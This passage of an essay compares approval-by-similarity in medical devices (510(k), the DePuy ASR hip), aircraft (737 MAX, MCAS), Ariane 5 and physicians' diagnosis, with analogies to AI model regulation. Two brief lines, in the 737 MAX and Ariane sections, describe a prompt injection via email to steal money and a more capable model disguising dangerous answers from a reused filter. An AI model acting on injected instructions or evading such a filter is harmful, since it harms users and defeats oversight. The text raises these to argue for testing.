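Most new medical devices in the United States reach patients because they resemble one already on sale. Under section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the manufacturer names one or more *predicate devices*, earlier products that it claims the new one is equivalent to. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees, it "clears" the device for sale. The cleared device can then be a predicate for the next one, forming a chain. The system dates from 1976, so there are decades of records on what happens as these chains grow.

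### What "substantially equivalent" means

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) gives tongue depressors as an example of class I, powered wheelchairs of class II and implantable pacemakers of class III. Class I devices usually need no formal testing, and class II devices typically go through 510(k). Class III devices are supposed to go through *premarket approval*, in which the manufacturer must use clinical data to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. A 510(k) application often relies on laboratory tests and a description.

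A device is *substantially equivalent* to its predicate if it has the same intended use and the same technological characteristics. The technology can differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the manufacturer has data showing that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. A finding of equivalence only compares the two devices, so, as *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* points out, the new device may perpetuate the flaws of a risky or ineffective predicate.

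The first predicates had so little evidence behind them because many devices were already on sale when Congress created the system on 28 May 1976. Congress let those devices stay on the market. It also let in new devices that were equivalent to one of them, so that makers of old products wouldn't have the market to themselves. Even class III devices could use this route until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or required full approval, which took much longer than Congress intended. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) counted 19 types of class III device that could still be sold without full approval in December 2012.

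A device can remain a predicate after its maker has voluntarily recalled it. It loses that status only if the FDA formally removes it from the market or a court finds it adulterated or misbranded.

### How a chain drifts

Surgical mesh shows how long the chains can get. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate, but that predicate had its own predicates, and so on. The median mesh had 33 ancestors, and one had 165. The ancestries spanned about seven generations on average. These counts are underestimates, because in 128 cases the public files didn't identify the predicates.

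Suppose each new device fails 10% more often than its predicate, for example 3.3% of the time instead of 3%. Laboratory tests would probably miss such a small change. After seven generations, the failure rate would be about 1.95 times the original rate (1.1<sup>7</sup>), but nobody would have compared the last device with the first. Manufacturers also fix faults, so devices can improve along a chain, and a long chain doesn't show that a device is bad. But it does make any trial of the first device weak evidence about the last.

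A company may also cite several predicates for different parts of one product. Each part then resembles something already on sale, even if nobody has used those parts together.

### The DePuy ASR hip

An artificial hip has a cup fixed in the pelvis and a ball that turns inside it. In a total hip replacement, the ball sits on a metal stem that the surgeon drives into the thigh bone. In *resurfacing*, the surgeon keeps the top of the bone and caps it. Most cups have a plastic lining, which wears out sooner in young, active patients, so manufacturers tried metal balls in metal cups. In theory, very smooth metal surfaces trap a film of fluid between them, so they hardly touch (Cohen, 2011, *Out of joint*).

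DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, launched its ASR hip in Europe in 2003 in two versions, one for resurfacing and one for total replacement. According to Joyce and Langton (2011), in *The Articular Surface Replacement (ASR™) artificial hip joint*, the cup was identical in both. In the United States, the two versions took different regulatory routes. The FDA considered resurfacing a new technique and asked for a clinical study. In that study, 4.9% of the ASR resurfacing group had fractures within two years, although experienced surgeons should see no more than about 1% a year. DePuy withdrew the application, and the FDA never approved the resurfacing version.

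The FDA cleared the total replacement through 510(k) in August 2005. It cleared a set of larger sizes in July 2008, 86 days after receiving the application. DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) lists the predicates, as does the 2008 file, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR XL MODULAR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*. DePuy claimed equivalence for the system as a whole, so the table matches parts to predicates by component type.

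| Part of the ASR total hip | Predicates in the 2005 file | Predicates in the 2008 file |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cup and ball | DePuy Pinnacle metal-on-metal cups; Wright Medical Transcend system | Two earlier ASR cup systems; larger sizes of Transcend |
| Sleeve joining ball to stem | DePuy Ultima ball and sleeves | Ultima ball and sleeves; an ASR sleeve |
| Stem | None listed | DePuy's Corail and Tri-Lock stems |

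The 2008 application contained no clinical data. DePuy described the change as simply adding cup sizes and claimed it raised no new issues of safety or effectiveness.

Ardaugh and colleagues traced these links back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 cups and 15 balls and sleeves. The metal-on-metal line ends with three hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Surgeons had abandoned all three because of high failure rates and concerns about metal debris. As an argument from analogy, the chain was therefore a reason to suspect the ASR. DePuy needed only to show that its hip was like earlier ones, and the similarities included the property that had caused the trouble. Manufacturers blamed the old failures on poor machining and expected modern methods to avoid them, but that was a claim about how the new hips *differed*, and it needed testing in patients.

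The design also had new features. The ASR cup was a single piece, shallower than a half-sphere, with a smaller gap between cup and ball than in the rival Birmingham hip. The sleeve let surgeons put a very large ball on a stem made for smaller ones. Joyce and Langton examined hips that surgeons had removed, and they commonly found wear at the cup's rim, especially where the surgeon had set the cup at a steep angle. The ball touches a shallow cup closer to its edge, so surgeons have less room for error in positioning the cup.

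Other total hips failed at the connection between the ball and the stem. One woman needed a second operation after 21 months, even though her cup was well positioned and its bearing surfaces had hardly worn. Debris from the connection had destroyed tissue around her hip joint. A resurfaced hip has no such connection, so a study of resurfacing could not have revealed this problem. Some of the resurfacing evidence also did not apply to the total hip, because the fractures were in the neck of the thigh bone, most of which a surgeon removes in a total replacement.

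Size was also an unreliable guide. Total replacements failed at every size, although small ASR resurfacings failed faster than large ones, which might have suggested that the bigger hips of 2008 would be safer. In *Femoral diameter and stem type are independent risk factors for ARMD*, Reito, Elo and colleagues (2015) followed 225 operations using ASR total hips with balls over 50 mm wide and estimated that only 52% of the hips lasted eight years.

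Evidence against the shared cup was public before the 2008 clearance. In 2007 the Australian joint replacement registry, which records operations across the country, reported that ASR resurfacings had twice the usual risk of a repeat operation. Cohen reports that the registry warned DePuy and the Australian regulator 17 times between 2007 and 2009. DePuy blamed surgeons' technique, but the registry found that surgeons who did many of these operations had the same failure rate as those who did few.

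DePuy recalled the ASR worldwide in August 2010. By then, British registry data showed that 13% of ASR total hip replacements had needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. Estimates of the number of ASRs sold or implanted worldwide, counting both versions, range from 93,000 to 96,000. If failure rates of 12% to 13% applied everywhere, there would be roughly 11,000 to 12,500 repeat operations in the first five years and more after that.

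A trial before approval might not have caught the ASR's high failure rate. The UK regulator argues that such trials may be too small and too short, and Langton's patients began to have problems after about two years. Suppose a trial gave 200 people the ASR and 200 a standard hip. At the rates in the Australian data, about 10 ASR patients and 4 others would need another operation within two years, a difference that could easily be chance. After five years the figures would be about 26 and 6, a clear difference, but few companies would wait that long. At two years, blood tests for metal, the suspected cause of harm, would have given a much clearer warning than counting failures. In DePuy's own two-year data, 30% of women and 7.5% of men had markedly raised levels.

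### What the recall figures show

One faulty hip implant doesn't show that the whole 510(k) route is unsafe. Critics often point to the FDA's most serious recalls. *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (2011) examined high-risk recalls from 2005 to 2009 and found that 80 of 113 recalled products, or 71%, had come through 510(k), according to Claims Journal (2011). Cardiovascular Business' *Most recalled cardiovascular devices gained FDA approval* gives almost the same share, 71.3%, for heart devices in serious recalls from 2013 to 2022.

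These shares mean little without the number of devices on each route, because nearly all devices go through 510(k). Dubin and colleagues studied every device that the FDA cleared or approved from 2008 to 2017 and followed each one until the end of 2019. The FDA uses "Class I" for the most serious recalls but also for the least risky devices.

| Route | Devices | Any recall | Class I recall |
|---|---|---|---|
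| 510(k) | 28,246 | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| Premarket approval | 310 | 27.1% | 5.2% |

Allowing for time on the market, fully approved devices had Class I recalls at 7.3 times the rate of 510(k) devices. This doesn't make full approval harmful or 510(k) safer, because Class III devices are the most likely to kill someone if they fail, and the FDA watches them more closely afterwards. The figures show that serious recalls are rare among 510(k) devices, most of which are fairly simple products. They can't show how metal-on-metal hips would have done under full approval, which is what matters in the ASR case.

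Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) lists the ASR recall as Class II, the middle category, so a count of Class I recalls would leave out one of the best-known failures of the 510(k) route.

Two studies in the medical journal JAMA in January 2023 are more useful because they compare 510(k) devices with each other. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Later devices with a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as matched devices without a recalled predicate (95% range 3.6 to 11.4).

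That is a strong association, but the recalled predicate may not be the cause. Some kinds of device are hard to make safely, and their makers will keep citing each other's products. Matching removes this problem only to the extent that the matched devices are comparable. The absolute risk is also modest. Dubin and colleagues put the chance of a Class I recall within nine years at 0.9% for a 510(k) device. If that were the baseline, 6.4 times the risk would be about 6%, so most devices with a recalled predicate would still avoid a serious recall. A sixfold difference is still very helpful to a reviewer deciding which applications to examine closely.

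The second study looked at features of the application itself. MedTech Dive reports that devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled, while devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled. Devices with older predicates may tend to have simple, settled designs, or decades of use may have already revealed the predicates' faults. Either way, an old predicate isn't necessarily a bad one, provided that people have used it and recorded the results.

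### The 2011 verdict and later reforms

In 2011, after reviewing the 510(k) process, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, recommended phasing it out. Its main objection was that comparing a device with a predicate can't establish the device's safety when nobody has established the predicate's. It did not claim that the devices on sale were generally dangerous, and Dubin's later figures suggest that they were not.

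The FDA kept the 510(k) process but began tightening it. It had a practical reason to keep it, since it clears about 2,800 devices a year this way and fully approves about 31. Industry also argues that stricter rules would keep improved products from patients. Cohen doubts this is true of hip implants, because patients already had plenty of choice without another untested design. More than 1,500 combinations of cup and stem were in use in Australia, though only 72 were common.

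Full approval has weaknesses too. Dubin and colleagues cite a finding that only 27% of the studies behind fully approved heart devices were randomised. Mooghali and colleagues studied 193 fully approved high-risk devices, and RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* reports that most device and trial characteristics had no significant association with later recalls. Mooghali and colleagues conclude that monitoring after sale is essential. The American College of Cardiology's *Class I Recalls of Cardiovascular Devices* (2024) notes that none of the 510(k) devices in its recall study had been subject to such monitoring. The Australian registry raised the alarm about the ASR.

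In May 2011, the FDA ordered manufacturers to study the metal-on-metal hips already on sale (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, 2012). In 2016, it began to require full approval for metal-on-metal hips.

The FDA's wider reforms concern the choice of predicate. In 2014 it barred companies from citing one predicate for a device's intended use and another for its technology, though they may still cite several predicates. According to Covington's *FDA Proposes Significant Shift to 510(k) Process in Draft Guidance* (2023), the agency proposed in 2018 to retire older predicates in favour of modern ones. The JAMA finding about age suggests this might not have helped much.

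In FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023), the agency took a better approach and looked at the predicate's record. It recommends a predicate that

- the FDA cleared using well-established methods
- meets or exceeds expected safety and performance
- has no unresolved safety problems in its design or use
- has had no recall related to its design.

A company that followed this advice would have found it hard to cite the three abandoned hip implants, though it could have cited a newer device descended from them whose faults hadn't yet appeared. The advice isn't binding, and it was still a draft in March 2026. Joseph Ross, a Yale professor of medicine, told Medical Xpress (2023) that closing the loophole for recalled predicates would take an act of Congress.

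### Devices that use AI

The FDA usually clears software that reads scans or heart traces through the 510(k) route as well. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced the predicates of AI-based devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021, and found that more than a third had an immediate predicate that didn't use AI. In radiology, the task often changed from one device to the next in a chain of predicates.

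A predicate without AI can be a reasonable comparison if both products do the same job and the company tests them on the same patients. For example, a program that outlines an organ on a scan can be checked against a manual outlining tool. But the older tool is no guide to faults specific to trained systems, such as doing worse on scans from machines that weren't represented in the training data. A change of task is more worrying. If one program measures a blood vessel and its successor decides which patients a doctor should see first, the first program's accuracy is poor evidence of how often the successor will miss an urgent case. Muehlematter and colleagues found few recalls that might have involved the AI itself, although these devices hadn't been on sale for long.

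AI software also changes after release. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, in which a company lists the changes it intends to make, their risks, and how it will test each one. The company can then make those changes without a new application. This works best for narrow changes with a clear test, such as retraining a program on scans from a new type of machine and requiring the same accuracy as before. It gives less protection against side effects that nobody thought to measure, such as those of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

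The law sensibly limits chains. A later device can use as its predicate only the version that the FDA reviewed before the changes, not the modified version, so small approved changes can't move the starting point for the next comparison.

### Comparison with the EU code

The EU code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" AI models has much in common with 510(k).

| Point of comparison | US 510(k) route | EU code |
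|---|---|---|
| Older products accepted by date | On sale before 28 May 1976 | On the market before 10 July 2025 |
| Newer products accepted as references | Include devices cleared only by equivalence | Must have been through the full process |
| Main test | Same use, with similar technology or data showing equal safety | No new route to harm, no higher benchmark scores, no known difference that adds material risk |
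| Known problems with the reference | A voluntary recall doesn't rule it out | Reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable rule it out |
| Who decides | The FDA, before sale | The provider, which reports to the AI Office |
| If the reference later loses its standing | The newer device normally keeps its clearance | The provider has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped |

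Both systems accept older products that nobody had to assess fully. The most important difference is in the second row. All the predicates in DePuy's 2005 file had come through 510(k), so under a rule like the code's, none could have served as a reference without a full assessment. DePuy could have gone back to a hip from before 1976, but it would have had to defend a direct comparison with a design that surgeons had abandoned. The code's rule should keep most chains of comparisons to a single link, unless exempted models can themselves become references.

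The code is also better at directing attention to the hazard. The ASR had the "same intended use" as every hip before it, but this had no bearing on whether the metal would wear. The code's conditions on new routes to harm and known differences would have meant asking about the ASR's shallow cup and sleeve.

510(k) is stricter than the code about who decides. An FDA reviewer has to agree that a device is equivalent to an earlier one before it goes on sale, and the agency rejected this route for the resurfacing version and asked for a study. Under the code, the company makes that judgement about its own model. DePuy kept blaming the way surgeons fitted the cup even though it had the blood results, the registry's warnings and its own surgeons' reports.

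## The Boeing 737 MAX: certification as a variant of an older aircraft

Aircraft makers, like makers of medical devices, can build on an earlier approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 as a changed version of the 737, which it had first certified in 1967. Two MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, false readings from a sensor made new flight-control software push the nose down repeatedly.

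### How a changed aircraft gets approved

Every aircraft design needs a *type certificate*. A manufacturer that changes a certified design can often apply to amend the existing certificate instead of getting a new one. Under the US *changed product rule*, the manufacturer must show that the changed parts, and any parts the change affects, meet the safety standards in force when it applies. It can use older standards if the change isn't significant or doesn't affect the part in question, or if meeting the new standard would be impractical or add little to safety.

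One aircraft can therefore meet standards from several decades at once. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities, found that the MAX's standards ranged in date from 1967 to 2012. It also found no criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support newer safety rules.

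The MAX was the twelfth variant of the original 737. Boeing listed 201 significant differences between it and the previous generation, the 737 NG, and the FAA agreed that the MAX was a significant change. These large changes came in a single step, unlike the slow drift that happens in long chains of medical devices.

### Why Boeing wanted a familiar aircraft

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, with engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing had been planning a completely new aircraft, but when American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for over a decade, was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets, Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites an estimate that this would cost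 $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new design.

Airlines save money when pilots can switch between two versions of an aircraft with little training. The FAA has five levels of "differences training", from A to E. A lecture or computer course is enough for Level B, while Level E requires a full flight simulator or a real aircraft. Boeing made Level B a design objective for the MAX and used it to sell the aircraft. It also agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per MAX if Southwest's pilots couldn't fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. The FAA eventually approved a computer course that it estimated would take about two hours.

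A familiar cockpit improves safety, since pilots who move between aircraft can mix up the controls. But the deal with Southwest gave Boeing a reason to keep training short whether or not the differences between the aircraft mattered.

### What MCAS did

The 737 sits low, and the NG's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches. To fit the MAX's larger engines, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. This changed the handling at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The nose tended to rise further, which could lead to a stall, a loss of lift from the wings. In one mandatory FAA test, a steep turn, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled back, although the rules require smooth resistance.

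Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. This kept the MAX's handling acceptable to the FAA and closer to the NG's. Boeing expanded MCAS in March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near stalls at low speed.

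| | First design | As certified |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for acting | High angle of attack and high g-force | High angle of attack was enough at low speed |
| Speeds | High only | High and low |
| Furthest movement per activation | 0.6° | 2.5° |
| Time to reach that limit at 0.27° per second | About 2 seconds | About 9 seconds |
| Angle sensors used at a time | One | One |

The g-force condition had worked as a second check. Under the first design, a false angle reading in ordinary level flight would not have activated MCAS, because the g-force would have been too low. Once Boeing removed that condition at low speed, a single faulty sensor could activate MCAS.

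Each MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between flights. The sensors stick out near the nose and are easy to damage. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases on US aircraft since the early 1990s in which birds, jetways or other ground equipment had damaged one.

### The two crashes

In October 2018 a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor, which read 21 degrees too high, to a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia. MCAS activated on the next flight, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem, and the crew cut the electric power to the stabiliser. The captain left this out of his log entry. The next day, 29 October, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing 189 people.

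On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings just after takeoff. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing 157 people. Boeing and the FAA tended to blame the pilots at first, although each captain had more than 5,000 hours on 737s.

Boeing had assumed that a pilot would respond correctly to an MCAS fault within four seconds, one to notice it and three to react. In that time the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot should be able to overcome. But the Lion Air crew also faced a shaking control column and false speed and altitude readings. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the four-second assumption. The FAA's guidance was for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. Its three-second reaction time dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot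 constantly.

Boeing also had evidence that four seconds could be too short. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and found the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing didn't give the FAA this test result. The pilot may have been unusually slow, since Boeing recorded that a typical response took about four seconds, but some of the thousands of pilots at airlines will be slow too.

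### A change assessed in pieces

One of the MAX's certification failures could have happened even if Boeing had hidden nothing, though accounts often merge it with others into a single story about a company hiding a dangerous system. The changed product rule covered each change and whatever the change affected. The angle sensor was the same as on the NG, and adding MCAS didn't affect it, so the sensor wasn't reviewed. But MCAS relied on the sensor's readings, so a sensor fault could now trigger MCAS and move the tail. This couldn't happen on the NG, which didn't have MCAS.

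The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes but did not cover their combined effects. It recommended that reviewers also examine anything that could affect a change.

Boeing and the FAA also assessed training needs one difference at a time. The FAA asked whether the many differences between the NG and the MAX might together require more than Level B training. Boeing answered that the guidance didn't require anyone to consider cumulative effects and that Boeing hadn't done so on any earlier project of this kind. The FAA accepted this answer in January 2016.

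OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o in April 2025 had likewise looked beneficial individually. An unchanged part can cause problems in AI systems too. Suppose a developer replaces the model in an email-reading assistant with one that can also make payments. An attacker can now steal money through a prompt injection in an email, even though the email tool hasn't changed.

### Assumptions from earlier versions

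Boeing analyzed the safety of MCAS, but mostly for an aircraft or a version of the software that it later changed. Its safety assessment covered the high-speed design. Boeing didn't update the assessment after extending MCAS to low speeds, because it considered high speed the critical case. An older analysis of the angle sensors covered only the worst combination of faults, with one sensor dead and the other giving false readings. Boeing already rated that combination catastrophic, so it didn't revisit the analysis after adding MCAS, even though MCAS had made a single false reading much more dangerous.

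Boeing also took a probability from guidance written for another purpose. It had to show that the probability of a hazardous MCAS failure was no more than one in 10 million. It multiplied the chance of the failure by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in an unusual part of its flight range, so the failure itself could be as likely as one in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests. In the crashes, a false reading set off MCAS soon after takeoff, so the fault did not have to coincide with a rare manoeuvre.

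Boeing's engineers didn't see MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had a system of that name. The tanker's version used at least two angle sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the column. The shared name was only a surface similarity, because the MAX's version had none of these risk-relevant features by the time the FAA certified it.

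Boeing reused its assumptions from earlier aircraft about how crews would respond to false angle readings, without formally checking them. It also assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced NG pilots, but some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and some new pilots, including the first officer of the Ethiopian flight, went straight to it.

### An incentive to look alike

In 2013 Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which also adjusts the stabiliser. On 30 March 2016, hours after the programme's leaders approved an expanded MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the expansion. The House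 Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure couldn't establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

Boeing denies hiding anything and points out that its staff repeatedly told the FAA and customers about MCAS by name and called it new. This is compatible with much of the criticism, because the FAA received the information in fragments that went to different groups, and its technical staff never had all of it.

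Boeing's wish to keep the MAX similar to the NG also influenced the cockpit. Newer airliners have a system that ranks warnings by urgency when several go off together. Boeing got an exception for the MAX after arguing that the system would be impractical and expensive, and would make the plane too different from the NG. Some experts believe the system could have reduced the crews' confusion.

This incentive made the engineering mistakes harder to catch, because a reviewer has less reason to examine a system described as an "addition to speed trim" than one described as a new system that can move the tail. The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing also had only 24 engineers, while about 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that certified parts of the aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that more direct FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have produced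 a safer design.

When a company claims that a new product is like an old one, a regulator should ask what the company gains if others accept the claim. Boeing stood to avoid a requirement that pilots train in a simulator. OpenAI's "not a frontier model" label meant that GPT-4.1 needed no system card, though nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the label for that reason.

### The case for variants, and the reforms

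Variants still have safety advantages. Engineers know how the old parts wear and fail, whereas a completely new aircraft brings faults that nobody has seen. Regulators grounded Boeing's 787, a new design, in January 2013 after two battery incidents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review credits the FAA's certification process with a major part in a record of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years. This figure doesn't separate variants from new designs, but variants are so common that such a record would be hard to achieve if they were usually dangerous.

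But an older aircraft's record is weak evidence about the parts of a variant that have changed, and the variant's own record takes a long time to build up. Airlines would have to fly a variant about 7.5 million times without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it crashes no more than once in 2.5 million flights. The MAX had been in service for 17 months before the Lion Air crash and had made far fewer flights than that.

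Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019. The FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and to leave pilots enough control to override it. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 and required simulator training, which Boeing had recommended in January 2020.

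In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The Act also directed the FAA to require assessments of how significant changes affect the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times, and to have manufacturers update those assessments when the design changes again. It gave the FAA more control over the company employees who do certification work on its behalf. In 2024 the FAA revised its general rule on system safety assessments, a rule that an advisory group had recommended changing in 2001.

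These reforms address both the piecemeal review and the outdated assumptions, but the incentive to keep aircraft alike is harder to remove. After December 2022, the Act barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern alerting system. Boeing hadn't finished certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10, and argued that pilots were safer with the same cockpit across the MAX family. Congress exempted both versions on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the whole family. Boeing may have been right about the cockpit, but aircraft had again been excused from a newer safety rule because they resembled an older one.

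### Ariane 5 flight 501

Reused software can fail even when nobody has changed it. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its navigation units ran software from Ariane 4, including a routine for aligning them before launch. The routine kept running briefly after lift-off. This had helped restart interrupted countdowns on earlier rockets but had no purpose on Ariane 5.

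The routine converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit number, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value stayed well below this limit, so engineers had left that conversion unprotected, though they had protected several others. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast. The value went over the limit, and the navigation unit shut down. The backup unit had failed a fraction of a second earlier because it was running the same software.

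The software had worked well on Ariane 4, but that record applied only to Ariane 4's flight path. The engineers hadn't included Ariane 5's path in the requirements for the navigation units or tested the units on it. When investigators later simulated the flight, they reproduced the failure.

A second sensor would have helped the MAX because two sensors rarely break in the same way at the same time. Ariane's backup couldn't help because it ran the same software on the same input, so it failed too. AI developers run a similar risk when they reuse a model's filter for dangerous answers on a more capable successor. The filter may have worked only because the old model couldn't disguise such answers, and the developers won't find out unless they test it on the new model's answers.

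## Physicians: diagnosing from a similar past patient

A doctor may match a patient to an earlier one in seconds and leave no record of it, whereas the engineers behind the 737 MAX and Ariane 5 left documents that investigators could trace. Norman, Young and Brooks (2007), who reviewed the research, conclude that this quick matching is central to diagnosis at every level of expertise, and that doctors probably can't observe themselves doing it. Psychologists therefore study it by experiment, choosing which earlier case a doctor sees and measuring how it changes the next diagnosis. This lets them separate the effect of likeness from the effects of other differences between the cases.

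### What one earlier case can do

*Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task* (Brooks, Norman and Allen, 1991) reports three experiments on skin disease with general practitioners and residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty). Some of the test cases looked like a case the doctors had already seen. Others had the same disease as an earlier case but looked different. The earlier cases helped more with the look-alikes. If they had only reminded doctors that the disease existed, they should have helped equally with both kinds. The effect was still there two weeks later, and was much the same whether doctors gave a quick impression or had to argue for several alternatives first. *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* (1997) estimates that likeness to a particular earlier example accounts for about 30% of diagnosis in the dermatology studies.

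Similarity helped there because the similar case had the same disease. Hatala, Norman and Brooks (1999), in *Influence of a Single Example on Subsequent Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, designed cases in which similarity was misleading. People reading electrocardiograms made more mistakes when a new patient shared surface features, in this case irrelevant personal details, with an earlier patient who had a different diagnosis.

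In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010) tested 36 medical residents in Rotterdam for *availability bias*, the tendency to think something likely because it comes easily to mind. The residents first judged six cases that came with a diagnosis, then quickly diagnosed eight new ones. Four of the new cases resembled earlier ones but had a different cause. The residents then went back over those four using structured reflection, a step-by-step review of the findings.

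| Mean score out of 4 | First-year residents | Second-year residents |
|---|---|---|
| Cases unlike the earlier ones | 1.42 | 2.19 |
| Look-alike cases, diagnosed quickly | 2.03 | 1.55 |
| The same look-alikes, after reflection | 2.31 | 2.03 |

The second-year residents did worse on cases that resembled one they had seen earlier, and they gave the earlier diagnosis about twice as often as when they hadn't seen a similar case. But the first-year residents did better on the similar cases, which availability bias doesn't predict. Perhaps a little experience makes doctors more willing to trust a match, although with only 18 residents in each year, chance could explain some of the difference. Reflection raised both groups' scores, but the residents were seeing these cases for the second time, so any second look might have helped.

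### The same reminder helps and harms

Li, Cheng and Liu (2020), in *Availability Bias Causes Misdiagnoses by Physicians*, measured the benefit and the harm in one trial. They randomly divided 46 medical residents in China into two groups. One group watched a news video about dengue fever and checked an encyclopedia entry on it. Six hours later, in what looked like an unrelated study, both groups chose the most likely diagnosis for eight patients. One patient had dengue and three had diseases that resemble it.

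| Patient's actual disease | Correct without the dengue material | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Dengue | 70% | 96% |
| Measles | 74% | 43% |
| Scarlet fever | 96% | 74% |
| Typhoid | 83% | 52% |

The residents who had read about dengue were much better at recognising it but much worse at recognising diseases that resembled it. They misdiagnosed a look-alike as dengue 23 times out of 69, compared with 7 times in the other group. The groups did not differ significantly on the four cases that didn't resemble dengue. *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* (Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues, 2014) had earlier found a similar effect with Wikipedia entries. Its 38 residents scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases that resembled a different one.

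Whether the reminder helps patients depends on how common dengue is among them. In Li's trial it raised accuracy by 26 percentage points on dengue and lowered it by an average of 28 on the other three diseases. If *q* is the share of these patients who have dengue, and the other three diseases are equally common, the reminder improves overall accuracy when 26*q* is greater than 28(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above about 52%. In the trial *q* was 25%, so the reminder lowered overall accuracy. During a dengue outbreak *q* might well be over half and the news would be full of dengue, so doctors who lean towards a disease they have just heard about aren't necessarily being foolish.

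### Failures to repeat the result

The bias doesn't always appear. Staal, Alsma and colleagues found no significant effect when they used the Rotterdam method in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021). They tested 117 residents at three hospitals in the Netherlands and the United States, over three times as many people as in the original study. They suggest that their cases had too many plausible diagnoses, which may have made residents think more carefully. That could be right, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

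Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, found no overall effect of seeing a similar case earlier in 62 residents either. They also tested how well each resident knew the *discriminating features* of the diseases, the findings that distinguish similar diseases. Over four look-alike cases, the half who knew these features less well gave the earlier diagnosis 0.97 times on average, compared with 0.35 times for the other half. The two halves hardly differed when they hadn't seen a similar case. They also had about the same years in practice and spent about the same time on each case, so neither experience nor speed explains the gap. However, the researchers didn't assign this knowledge at random, and residents who had it may have been better doctors in other ways.

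Together, the studies suggest that a similar recent patient can mislead a doctor, but mainly one who doesn't know how to tell the two diseases apart. This is close to Bartha's rule about critical differences. A doctor who knows which difference matters can notice the resemblance and still reject the earlier patient's diagnosis for the new one.

### Slowing down or learning the differences

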